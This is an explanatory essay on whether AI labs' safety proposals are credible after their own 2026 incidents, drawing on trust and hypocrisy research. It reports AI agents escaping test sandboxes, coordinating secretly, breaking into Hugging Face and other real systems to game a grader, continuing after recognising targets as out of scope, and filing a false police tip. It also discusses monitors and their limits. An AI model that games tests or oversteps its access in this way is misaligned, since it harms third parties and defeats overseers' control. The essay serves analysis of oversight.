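# Are safety standards credible when AI labs propose them after their own failures?

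## What went wrong at AI labs in 2026, and what standards did they then propose?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before they release a model, they test its abilities, including how well it can break into computer systems. In the summer of 2026, several labs disclosed that models undergoing these tests had reached the open internet and broken into the real systems of organisations that had no part in the testing. Within weeks, some of these labs were proposing safety standards for the whole industry.

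OpenAI is the clearest case of a lab proposing standards in an area where it had just failed. In July its models broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour, but according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, "these monitors did not run on the evaluations in this incident." Two weeks later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for industry standards for monitoring frontier AI and named monitoring as the most urgent place to start.

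A proposal like Lehane's is a post-incident standard, meaning a safety practice that a company proposes for itself and others after its own incident. How much it should count depends on the company's standing, which is how much reason others have to give weight to its views on what the rules should be. Standing rests partly on knowledge and partly on trust, and an incident can add to a company's knowledge while reducing trust in it. OpenAI now knows more than almost anyone about how a group of AI agents gets out of a test environment, but it also missed the signs for weeks.

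Trust depends in turn on who writes and enforces the rules. Under self-regulation, the companies bound by the rules, or a body they control, do both. Trust also depends on how much a promise demands of the company making it. Cheap talk is a statement that is as easy to make insincerely as sincerely, so it proves little. A costly signal is an act that an insincere party would find too burdensome to imitate, so it is evidence of sincerity.

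### The Hugging Face incident

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI explains in its technical report of 26 August that it ran the tasks in sandboxes, computing environments cut off from the internet and from the rest of the company. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop a model from carrying out attacks, because it wanted to find the upper limit of what the models could do. It ran many separate agents of each of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that it never intended to release, and the prototype did most of the damage.

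The trouble started two months earlier, in training runs unrelated to ExploitGym. On 12 May an agent that was missing a file posted a note asking for it on an internal service that agents used to fetch software. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so agents that OpenAI had set up to work alone now shared a message board. By 26 May some of them had also used a flaw in the service to reach the open internet, which was forbidden. Around that date a team inside OpenAI observed both the message board and the internet access, but the leaders who handled the company's security response in July were not aware of the board or what it meant.

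Staff had a better chance to stop it in June. On the 26th, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the software service. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the evaluation and the message board. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents continued for another week, until the volume of their activity brought the service down late on 4 July. Responders only then discovered that the agents had taken it over. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the routes they knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the first minutes of 8 July agents were on the internet again.

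Once there, the agents looked for answers to their tasks and inferred that Hugging Face might host them. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems by combining login credentials exposed on the public internet with previously unknown flaws in those systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own research network, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool.

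The agents did all this to cheat on a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that set. Most of the agents already had the right answer. They had read the public description of the test and reasoned that the grader would also check how they had reached it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the grader did not contain. Some wrote in their reasoning that they were attacking a third party, possibly out of scope, and continued. A few declined to take part. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's post-mortem, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Much of this appeared in plain English in the agents' reasoning, which matters for the argument about standards because a monitor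 that read the reasoning could have found a good deal of evidence.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and was the first to disclose it publicly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an attack that an autonomous AI system had run from start to finish. The company's detection software had picked up the signals. Its staff had closed the security hole, rebuilt the affected machines, worked through a log of more than 17,000 events and reported the attack to law enforcement, but they did not know whose model had carried it out.

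OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were responsible either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents inside its network, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that two of these matched credentials it had already replaced. OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible. It had made the connection nine days after the first break-in, and Hugging Face's account of the incident had been public for the last four of those days.

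OpenAI's first account was less complete than its later ones. In its July post, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the anomalous activity "internally". That is true of the alert on 19 July, but it could leave readers thinking that OpenAI had caught the break-in. The post did not mention the sightings in May or the decision on 27 June to let the run continue. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that executives elsewhere in the industry pressed for details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions by saying the investigation was still open. The August documents included the missed warnings but described them inconsistently. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that the early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, and in the blog post of the same day that they "should" have.

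OpenAI deserves credit for publishing facts as embarrassing as the June decision, but outsiders have had few ways to check that part of the story. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety research organisations, to investigate, and they published a 91-page analysis. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The May message board, the 27 June alert and the hurried rebuild all came before that period, and OpenAI's late detection came after it. The security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings, but OpenAI had hired it to assist the company's lawyers.

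### The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing 141,006 of its own past test runs on 23 July. By the next day it had found three intrusions, which it described on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, Anthropic had told its model, Claude, that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But internet access was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment. Claude therefore didn't have to break out of the environment to reach the internet, as OpenAI's agents had.

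The three models then behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target, reached several hundred rows of production data, and kept going after it had identified the system as real in its reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further in. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The earliest of these events happened in April. The two victims that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing, so they might never have found out without the review.

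Anthropic's first account of its failures, like OpenAI's, was more favourable than its later one. In its July post, Anthropic judged the three cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning the model's disposition to behave as its developers intend. By 9 September the company had disclosed a fourth intrusion, and in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that month, it called the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

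Another Anthropic report, on 9 October, covered unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and ordinary internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable.

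Much less is public about the other two companies, Meta and Google. Meta disclosed in early August that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system, and it attributed the model's internet access to a misconfiguration by an independent testing company, according to a news article posted by US congressman Ted Lieu's office (*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini models had entered the systems of three companies, and Google confirmed that its models had got into real systems during tests.

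### New rules for OpenAI's own research

OpenAI published its new internal rules on 18 August in a post on "pacing model development", in which it also announced a two-week pause in some training. The rules cover isolation, monitoring and alignment.

OpenAI now requires a stronger sandbox for any workload that runs code written by a model. It has also added network controls, designed so that one compromised program or supporting service alone does not open a path to the internet, and is building tools that use its own models to attack these barriers continuously. Its alignment requirements are looser. OpenAI wants "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" throughout training but does not say how much evidence would be enough. It also wants more training in honesty, and wants the systems that score a model's work to get better at detecting unsafe conduct.

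OpenAI's monitoring rules are the most exact. The company acknowledged that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly internal use of frontier models and its largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. Under the new rules, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at each step of its output and pass suspicious cases to more intensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the concern looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. These rules apply to all tool-using evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training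 by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, OpenAI's next major model, they apply to any use with tools.

OpenAI says monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A company with no real interest in monitoring would want to avoid that ongoing expense, so accepting it could be evidence that a lab is serious. But it counts as evidence only if outsiders can see that the monitors are running, and they cannot see that from a blog post.

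OpenAI says that its current monitors, had they been in place in July, would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is OpenAI's own estimate, and it benefits from hindsight because the company had been tuning its monitors for retrospective reviews to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. On 27 June, staff received an alert and connected it to the message board, but they let the run continue. Faster alerts would not have changed that decision, but the rule that a team must pause unless it can rule out danger might have, because it reverses the default on which the on-call staff acted.

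It is unclear how far OpenAI regards these rules as a response to its failure. Its post named two causes, the Hugging Face incident and the early test results for Astra. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the published safety policy that says which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The company told reporters that the new measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Eight days later it wrote that it was strengthening safeguards "in response to this incident" and, separately, to Astra's capabilities. Both causes probably contributed. That makes it harder to judge whether OpenAI learns from accidents,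 because a company that tightens its rules when a stronger model arrives may be following a plan it already had.

### From house rules to industry standards

OpenAI moved almost at once from governing itself to advising others. Sam Altman, its chief executive, responded to the August announcement by saying that the whole industry would eventually have to cooperate around common safety standards, and that OpenAI would act by itself until then. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported his remarks in *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变* (2026).

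In his post of 9 September, Lehane wrote that developers should have a duty to monitor for misaligned behaviour and to demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place. He said companies should have to notify affected parties promptly in writing when a model under development or evaluation gets past another organisation's security controls without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. He also wanted Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules for the handful of companies at the frontier, with common testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. He urged labs to start straight away on voluntary, industry-led standards, which would complement those rules, not replace them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since planned a body for that purpose, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

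Lehane also endorsed four California bills. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors. SB 1119 deals with children's use of companion chatbots, and AB 1864 with screening orders for synthetic genes. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the four in the past, and attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. All four had already passed and were on their way to the governor, so the endorsements came too late to affect the legislature's votes.

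The notice requirement would have changed little in July, although it seems to address those events most directly. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it realized its models were responsible. Anthropic identified its three intrusions on 24 July and notified the victims it could reach on the 27th. The long delays came earlier, since OpenAI took nine days to notice what its models had done and Anthropic took up to three months. A duty to notify helps only if a lab is monitoring its models, so it depends on the monitoring standard.

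The monitoring standard also has a weakness. Three days before Lehane wrote, OpenAI's chief scientist reported in *An Alien Mind* that the company's ability to rely on reading its models' reasoning is "progressively diminishing" (Pachocki, 2026). Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out. Pachocki thinks these problems may be solvable, perhaps by combining the reading of reasoning with direct inspection of a model's internal activity, which the August system already does in part. Still, an industry standard built on the method that would have worked in July could be out of date by the time other companies adopt it.

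His own proposal goes further than monitoring. He argues that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common "until shared safety bars are established". He wants policies that companies now write for themselves, such as the Preparedness Framework, to become widely mandated conditions for continuing development, which third-party auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. But neither Pachocki nor Lehane says what result, on what test, would oblige every lab to slow down. Without that threshold, a company can agree in principle while committing itself to very little.

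On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for AI models' capabilities to improve more slowly so that safety work can keep up (Amodei, 2026). He says this does not mean halting training. He wants the slowdown because AI is increasingly speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, and because the Hugging Face incident showed him what a group of misaligned agents will attempt. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over the entire internet. He adds that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

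His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, to report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, which he says will need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its competitors.

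Of the proposals made that autumn, embedded evaluators come closest to addressing the problem that METR and Redwood ran into, when the company under review chose the seven days they could examine. Amodei concedes that although Anthropic's own reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reads this as an admission that a long report is not necessarily complete.

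### Matching the failures to the proposals

| What failed | What followed | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning monitors on the ExploitGym runs | Monitoring of all tool-using training and evaluations (OpenAI); a duty to monitor (Lehane) | OpenAI now; all frontier developers if adopted |
| Test environments with a way out to the internet | Stronger sandboxes and network controls (OpenAI); closer checks on contractors (Anthropic) | Each company itself |
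| Warnings in May and June that led nobody to stop the runs | Clearer escalation rules; pause unless staff can rule out danger (OpenAI) | OpenAI |
| Victims who had to find out for themselves, or never did | Prompt written notice (Lehane) | All frontier developers if adopted |
| Models that cheated and kept attacking | More alignment training (OpenAI); shared safety bars (Pachocki) | OpenAI now; all labs once someone sets the bars |
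| An outside review limited to dates the company chose | Embedded evaluators (Amodei) | Anthropic now; other labs if governments require it |

The third row differs from the others because OpenAI responded by changing its internal procedures, not by proposing an industry standard. Yet the decision to let a compromised run continue was arguably the most consequential human error of the summer. Lehane lists clearer escalation rules among OpenAI's own changes, but the industry standards he calls for cover monitoring and notice. Under those standards, another lab could still receive an alert, understand it and let the run continue.

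The proposals do not address some of the failures. The intrusions that Anthropic described in July and the one at Meta happened because outside contractors had misconfigured test environments. Anthropic promised to check its vendors more rigorously and encouraged other labs to review theirs, but no company proposed a standard that a test environment must meet before a dangerous evaluation begins. The two California bills on assessors and auditors concern who is qualified to judge a model and do not cover the security of test environments.

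Another gap is that labs would still decide for themselves when to restart after an incident. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations two days after finding that agents had taken over part of its infrastructure, before its response leaders understood how the agents had been communicating. Its new procedures will define more clearly who may approve a restart, but all of those people will come from within the company. Amodei's evaluators could observe and report on such a decision, but he does not give them the power to block it.

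Hugging Face rebuilt servers, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and had staff working around the clock to repel an attack that turned out to come from another company's test. OpenAI helped with the investigation and gave Hugging Face access to models for defensive work. The labs offered to notify victims, but neither OpenAI's posts nor Amodei's three steps require a lab to pay for the damage its tests do to others.

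## Does a failure make a lab's proposals more or less believable?

Whether a lab has the standing to propose safety rules after an incident combines three questions: whether the lab now knows more about the danger, whether it has a moral right to tell others what to do, and whether outsiders should take its word. A single incident can strengthen the case for answering yes to one of these questions and weaken it for another.

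The Hugging Face incident left OpenAI with weeks of logs that nobody else had, though having logs does not guarantee that a company will learn from them. According to the same logs, staff let the run continue after an alert, which is a reason to have less confidence in OpenAI's judgement.

A lab's advantage in knowledge shrinks as it publishes. OpenAI has released a technical report, and METR and Redwood have released their analysis, so engineers elsewhere can study much of what happened without asking OpenAI. Hugging Face, the victim, also learned a good deal about the attack. OpenAI's opinion deserves special weight mainly on matters it hasn't disclosed, and on those, outsiders have to decide whether to trust it.

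### A worked example

Outsiders can use Bayes' rule to work out how much an incident should change their trust in a lab. They compare how likely the incident would be if the lab were trustworthy with how likely it would be if the lab were not. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose labs are either careful or careless, and an outsider thinks a lab is 60% likely to be careful. In any year, a careful lab has a 10% chance of an incident and a careless one has a 40% chance. Out of 100 such labs, 60 would be careful and 6 of those would have an incident. The other 40 would be careless and 16 of those would have one. Only 6 of the 22 labs with incidents would be careful, so after an incident the outsider's belief that the lab is careful should fall from 60% to 27%.

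Now the lab proposes an industry standard. If careful and careless labs are equally likely to do that, the proposal isn't evidence either way, and the figure stays at 27%. But suppose the lab also publishes a detailed and embarrassing account of what went wrong, and that careful labs do this 80% of the time and careless ones 20% of the time. On average, 4.8 of the 6 careful labs and 3.2 of the 16 careless ones would publish, so the probability that the lab is careful returns to 4.8 out of 8, or 60%.

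| What the outsider learns | Chance if the lab is careful | Chance if it is careless | Belief that it is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 60% |
| The lab has an incident | 10% | 40% | 27% |
| It then proposes a standard that either type would propose | Same | Same | 27% |
| It also publishes a damaging account by choice | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| Or it publishes that account under pressure | 80% | 60% | 33% |

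The last row matters for OpenAI because Hugging Face had already published its own account and gone to law enforcement, so even a careless lab might have expected exposure and decided to confess. Anthropic could more easily have stayed silent, because the two victims it could reach had noticed nothing. Its disclosure is therefore better evidence of care than OpenAI's, although OpenAI's confession had already put every lab under suspicion.

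The result also depends on how often careful labs have incidents. Four companies disclosed intrusions within a few months, which suggests that incidents may be common even among labs that try hard to avoid them. If a careful lab's yearly chance were 30% instead of 10%, an incident would lower the belief that the lab is careful only from 60% to 53%. We would then learn little about that lab from the incident, but a good deal about the whole industry. Careful labs also look harder for incidents. Anthropic found its first three intrusions by searching its old test runs, and a lab that never searched would have had a cleaner record.

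### Trust is easier to lose than to regain

In the example, one good disclosure exactly cancels one incident. Real audiences seem less forgiving. *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) describes a study in which 103 college students rated how much each of 45 imaginary news events about a nuclear power plant near their homes would change their trust in the plant's managers. Bad news had a much larger effect than good news. The only favourable event that raised trust substantially was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down. The embedded evaluators that Amodei has proposed for AI labs would have no such authority.

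*Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) found the same imbalance in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. It also looked at what people believed beforehand. Those who already dislike a technology may find bad news about it more convincing, which would make trust look more fragile than it is. Two surveys about nuclear power and the food supply, reported in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), are consistent with this, since people's reactions depended on their initial trust in the industry as well as on whether the news was good or bad.

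Trust in AI companies was already low before the 2026 incidents. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, as did 55% of the AI experts surveyed. The PR firm Edelman reported in 2024 that 35% of Americans trusted AI companies, down from 50% five years earlier. Both surveys came well before the incidents, so they give a baseline but don't measure how much trust the labs lost afterward.

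In September 2026, sceptics also distrusted people who might vouch for the labs. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that they objected to METR as an outside evaluator because of its financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Many safety research organisations employ former lab staff or accept free use of the labs' models. A favourable audit will do little to persuade an audience that distrusts both the company and its auditors.

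### Failures of competence and failures of integrity

How far trust recovers depends on what kind of failure people think occurred. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked 200 business students to play a manager hiring a tax accountant. Each watched a videotaped interview in which the recruiter raised a complaint that the applicant had filed a tax return understating a client's income in her last job. Half heard that she did not know the tax rules well enough (a failure of competence), and the others heard that she had done it deliberately (a failure of integrity). She then either apologised and took responsibility or denied the charge.

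The students rated her integrity on a seven-point scale. When the complaint was about competence, she scored 5.3 after an apology and 4.3 after a denial. When it was about integrity, she scored 2.7 after an apology and 4.4 after a denial. Kim and colleagues explain that one mistake does not prove incompetence, because good performers have bad days. But people assume that an honest person would never cheat, so admitting to one dishonest act seems to prove dishonesty.

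A second experiment, with 444 students, added an official ruling that the applicant was guilty or innocent. Apologising still worked better than denial for failures of competence. But when the ruling found her guilty of deliberate misreporting, her integrity score was about the same whether she had confessed (2.6) or lied (2.7). The students were less willing to hire her if she had lied, but on most measures they barely penalised the lie. Public reaction may therefore be a poor guide to whether a company has been honest.

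Every version used the same tax return and changed only the explanation, so anyone who has failed has good reason to describe the failure as incompetence. Most of what OpenAI has admitted does fit that description: monitors that were not running, a hurried rebuild, and an alert that staff misjudged. But its July post left out the earlier warnings, which raises a question of integrity. OpenAI may not have known everything by then, but if it knew about the June decision and chose not to mention it, that omission should hurt its credibility more than the inactive monitors do.

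In two laboratory studies in different countries, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007, *Silence Speaks Volumes*) found that declining to comment was a poor response to both kinds of accusation. Like an apology, it leaves the suspicion of guilt in place, and like a denial, it gives no sign that anything will change. OpenAI's president did roughly this in July when he told journalists that the investigation was still open.

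### Owning up before someone else does

Psychologists call it "stealing thunder" when someone reveals damaging information before another party can. Fennis and Stroebe (2013) tested this tactic for companies in *Softening the blow*. They gave 65 students a news article about a drug that caused headaches. In one version the manufacturer had announced the problem, and in the other an outside agency had exposed it. The students could then order a free health-check disc from the same manufacturer. Of the 34 who read that the company had come forward, 20 ordered the disc, compared with 4 of the 31 who read that the agency had exposed the problem. The difference is large, but the sample is small and ordering a free disc carries little risk.

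In a later experiment, Fennis and Stroebe told 71 students about a chemical spill in the Rhine and varied the company's past record. Coming forward helped a company with a bad reputation but made no difference to one with a good reputation. The researchers suggest that people do not expect candour from a company they distrust. On that reasoning, AI labs have more to gain from admitting failures than a well-liked company.

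This explanation draws on Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978), who studied speakers arguing against their own interest. Participants read a speech in favour of protecting the environment. They found it more persuasive when the speaker had a pro-business background or was addressing a pro-business audience, because they had expected the opposite message and could not attribute the speech to bias. People give less credit to a message that serves the speaker than to one that does not.

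Labs' disclosures pass this test more easily than their proposals do. Publishing the June decision embarrassed OpenAI and brought it no obvious commercial benefit. Calls for industry-wide rules are harder to judge, since rules can also protect companies that are already ahead. The technology investor Gavin Baker, whom Olson quotes, said that Amodei was surely sincere in proposing new rules and that they would be good for Anthropic's business in the long run. Someone who agrees with Baker can discount the proposal without doubting Amodei's sincerity.

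Disclosing a failure may also lose its benefit when the motive is obvious. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that self-disclosure by an organisation was effective when people were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. That aim is hard to miss when a lab admits a failure and lobbies in the same document. OpenAI left two weeks between its technical report and Lehane's article, but many readers will have connected them.

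Details about the confession also help. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, told 201 Canadian students about a fictional politician who campaigned against corruption and whose team had taken money from a banned donor. Some students also read why he had decided to confess, or how his team had discovered the problem. Across this and five further experiments, such details made the wrongdoer seem more trustworthy, even when he did nothing to repair the harm, but no more expert. A company that explains its confession well can therefore seem more trustworthy before it has fixed anything.

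### Advising others against one's own mistake

A lab that failed to monitor its models and then tells others to monitor theirs can be accused of hypocrisy. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) argue that people dislike hypocrites so much because of their false signalling. Someone who condemns a behaviour implies that they don't do it themselves, and listeners feel cheated when they find out otherwise.

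In the first of five experiments, 619 people read about characters in situations such as exam cheating and doping. They thought better of a character who condemned the misconduct, but only if they did not know how that character had behaved. In another experiment, 451 people rated wrongdoers who had condemned the act (32 on average), falsely denied doing it (36) or said nothing (45). The gap between the hypocrites, who had condemned the act, and the liars was small (about a quarter of a standard deviation). A replication with 338 people did not confirm that gap, but it was too small to settle the matter. In both the original experiment and the replication, people rated hypocrites and liars clearly lower than silent wrongdoers.

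The most relevant experiment for AI labs tested "honest hypocrites", who condemn an act but admit that they sometimes do it themselves. People judged them no more harshly than wrongdoers who kept quiet. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* explains that the confession works because it corrects the false impression that they don't do what they condemn. In the last experiment, characters confessed to a different offence of equal seriousness, and this did not make people more forgiving.

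By the time Lehane called for an industry duty to monitor, OpenAI had admitted that its own monitors were not running on the tests in question. He was recommending a practice that OpenAI had already admitted neglecting, so on this theory he was not sending a false signal. But admitting to poor monitoring would not excuse a lab that calls for slower development while privately speeding up.

Under a rival theory, confession does less to prevent charges of hypocrisy. In *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy*, O'Connor, Effron and Lucas (2020) report seven experiments with 3,468 participants in support of the idea that people see hypocrisy whenever someone enjoys an unearned moral benefit, even if that person has deceived nobody. A lab that confesses everything could still seem hypocritical if it came out of the incident with a reputation as the industry's leader on safety.

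Advice seems to be more acceptable when the adviser has suffered for a mistake. *Do as I say, not as I've done* (Effron and Miller, 2015) compared advisers who had suffered for a misdeed with advisers who had not, in six experiments, a replication and a follow-up. Observers thought that those who had suffered had more right to give advice and were less hypocritical and self-righteous, and the people receiving their advice reacted with less anger. When advisers wanted to establish their right to speak, they emphasised how much they had suffered.

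OpenAI suffered some consequences, including a pause in training and a good deal of public criticism, but neither its proposals nor Amodei's would make a lab pay for damage to others. Effron and Miller's findings suggest that a lab that compensated its victims would meet less resistance when it gave advice. They also found that concerns about whether someone is entitled to give advice differ from concerns about whether the advice will persuade, so compensation would not make the advice more correct.

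Two other findings are less encouraging for frontier labs. Dong and colleagues (2021) found that hypocrisy provokes more outrage when the hypocrite seems competent, even in an unrelated field, and few companies have a stronger reputation for technical skill than frontier labs. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology's summary of research by Huppert and colleagues, people who admit that a moral rule has exceptions fare worse socially than hypocrites do. That gives a lab a reason to endorse a stricter rule than it expects to keep.

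### From individuals to companies

Most of these experiments asked students or online volunteers to judge a fictional person from a page of text or a short video. A company is harder to judge as a single character, because the team that ignored an alert may have nothing to do with the team that writes the standards. A company can also respond in ways that an individual cannot, such as dismissing staff, adding rules and setting up oversight committees. Kim and colleagues listed these three responses for future research to test, but their own experiments covered none of them. Standards proposed after an incident are the same kind of response and are also untested.

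The distinction between competence and integrity seems to apply to organisations too. Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi (2025) review research on organisations in which moral failures reduced trust more than performance failures did, and apologies repaired less of the damage. They also cite evidence that people find a response more sincere when it mentions changes in procedure. The advice on apologising conflicts. Fuoli and colleagues note that specialists in crisis communication have generally recommended an apology as the best way to restore a company's image, whereas the experiments on individuals favour denial when the accusation is of deliberate abuse. The evidence on coming forward is the most directly applicable, because Fennis and Stroebe studied companies directly.

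A bigger limitation is that all of these experiments measure how trustworthy someone seems rather than how trustworthy they are. The two can differ widely, as they did for the participants who were equally unimpressed by confession and by lying. Regulators and other labs can judge trustworthiness better than the students could, because they can ask for documents and compare a company's statements over time.

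### Does hypocrisy remove the right to blame?

Philosophers who write about standing mostly mean the right to blame someone. Fritz and Miller (2018), in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, argue that hypocrites lose this right. A hypocrite is disposed to blame others for a fault but excuse himself for it without a good reason. He therefore treats himself as an exception to rules that bind everyone equally. The right to blame others comes from that equality, so he gives up the right by rejecting it.

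Bell (2013), in *The Standing to Blame*, disagrees. A hypocrite's criticism may be unattractive and reveal a flaw in his character, but Bell sees no reason why his own faults should stop it from being accurate or from teaching the wrongdoer and bystanders what the standard is. The disagreement is about whether the authority to blame depends on the critic's attitude to his own conduct or only on what the other person did.

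OpenAI fares reasonably well on either view if it holds itself to the same rule. Fritz and Miller object to unequal treatment, so a company that has admitted its fault and would be bound by its own proposal keeps its right to speak. Proposing a standard is also different from blaming anyone. The objection would become serious if a lab condemned a competitor for weak monitoring while excusing its own.

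Cohen (2006), writing about who may condemn terrorists, argues that people can also lose the right to condemn a wrong by sharing responsibility for it. This objection fits the labs better than hypocrisy does, because they are building the dangerous models they warn about, and confessing does not change that. It may be why some critics find the warnings hard to listen to even when they fully agree with them.

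### Judging a proposal without its author

None of this determines whether a proposal is any good. Scientific American, discussing public figures who broke the rules they preached, observes that charges of hypocrisy are often irrelevant and distract from more important questions. *Hufflepuff Cynicism on Hypocrisy*, a forum post, argues that whether an adviser follows his own advice is weak evidence of whether the advice is sound. If monitoring would have caught the agents in July, other labs should monitor their models, whatever they think of OpenAI.

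That reply works for the parts of a proposal that outsiders can check. Anyone can assess Lehane's idea that a company should promptly notify those whose systems its models have broken into, because the reasons for it are public. But accepting OpenAI's estimate of how early its new monitors would have caught the agents requires trusting the company's testimony.

A lab's character matters to whether its proposals are believable. Bloomfield, in *The Character of the Hypocrite*, distinguishes between acting hypocritically and being a hypocrite, and argues that hypocrites' testimony is not trustworthy. One lapse does not show that a company is a hypocrite. It would be better evidence if the company's first accounts of its failures repeatedly turned out to be more flattering than later accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic have each already given one such first account.

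Omissions are the hardest part of a proposal to judge on merit, because a reader can evaluate every standard a lab proposes and still not notice which ones it left out. Lehane's proposals, for example, include no duty to stop a run after an alert. Outsiders could see that gap only because OpenAI had published the June decision two weeks earlier.

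## Do organisations learn from their own accidents?

The case for listening to a lab that has failed depends on the assumption that organisations learn from their failures. Researchers have tested this in industries with long accident records, and most studies suggest that companies do learn, though often more from other companies' accidents than from their own, and the lessons tend to fade.

### How researchers measure learning

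A falling accident rate is weak evidence that a company learned from its own accidents. American Airlines had 24.8 accidents per million departures in the late 1950s and 3.8 in the early 1980s, but aircraft also improved, so an airline with no accidents of its own might have become safer too. Researchers therefore ask whether a company's rate falls further after its accidents than its size, its age and the industry's progress would predict. They also have to allow for luck, because a normal year usually follows an unusually bad one even if nobody changes anything.

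In *Learning from Complexity* (2002), Haunschild and Sullivan made this comparison for 310 US airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and lesser safety incidents between 1983 and 1997, averaging about four per 100,000 departures. They used official reports to sort the causes into 23 categories, then measured how varied each airline's causes had been over the previous three years. Their index was −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. It is zero when all the causes fall into one category and 1.39 when they divide equally among four.

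### Airlines, railways and rockets

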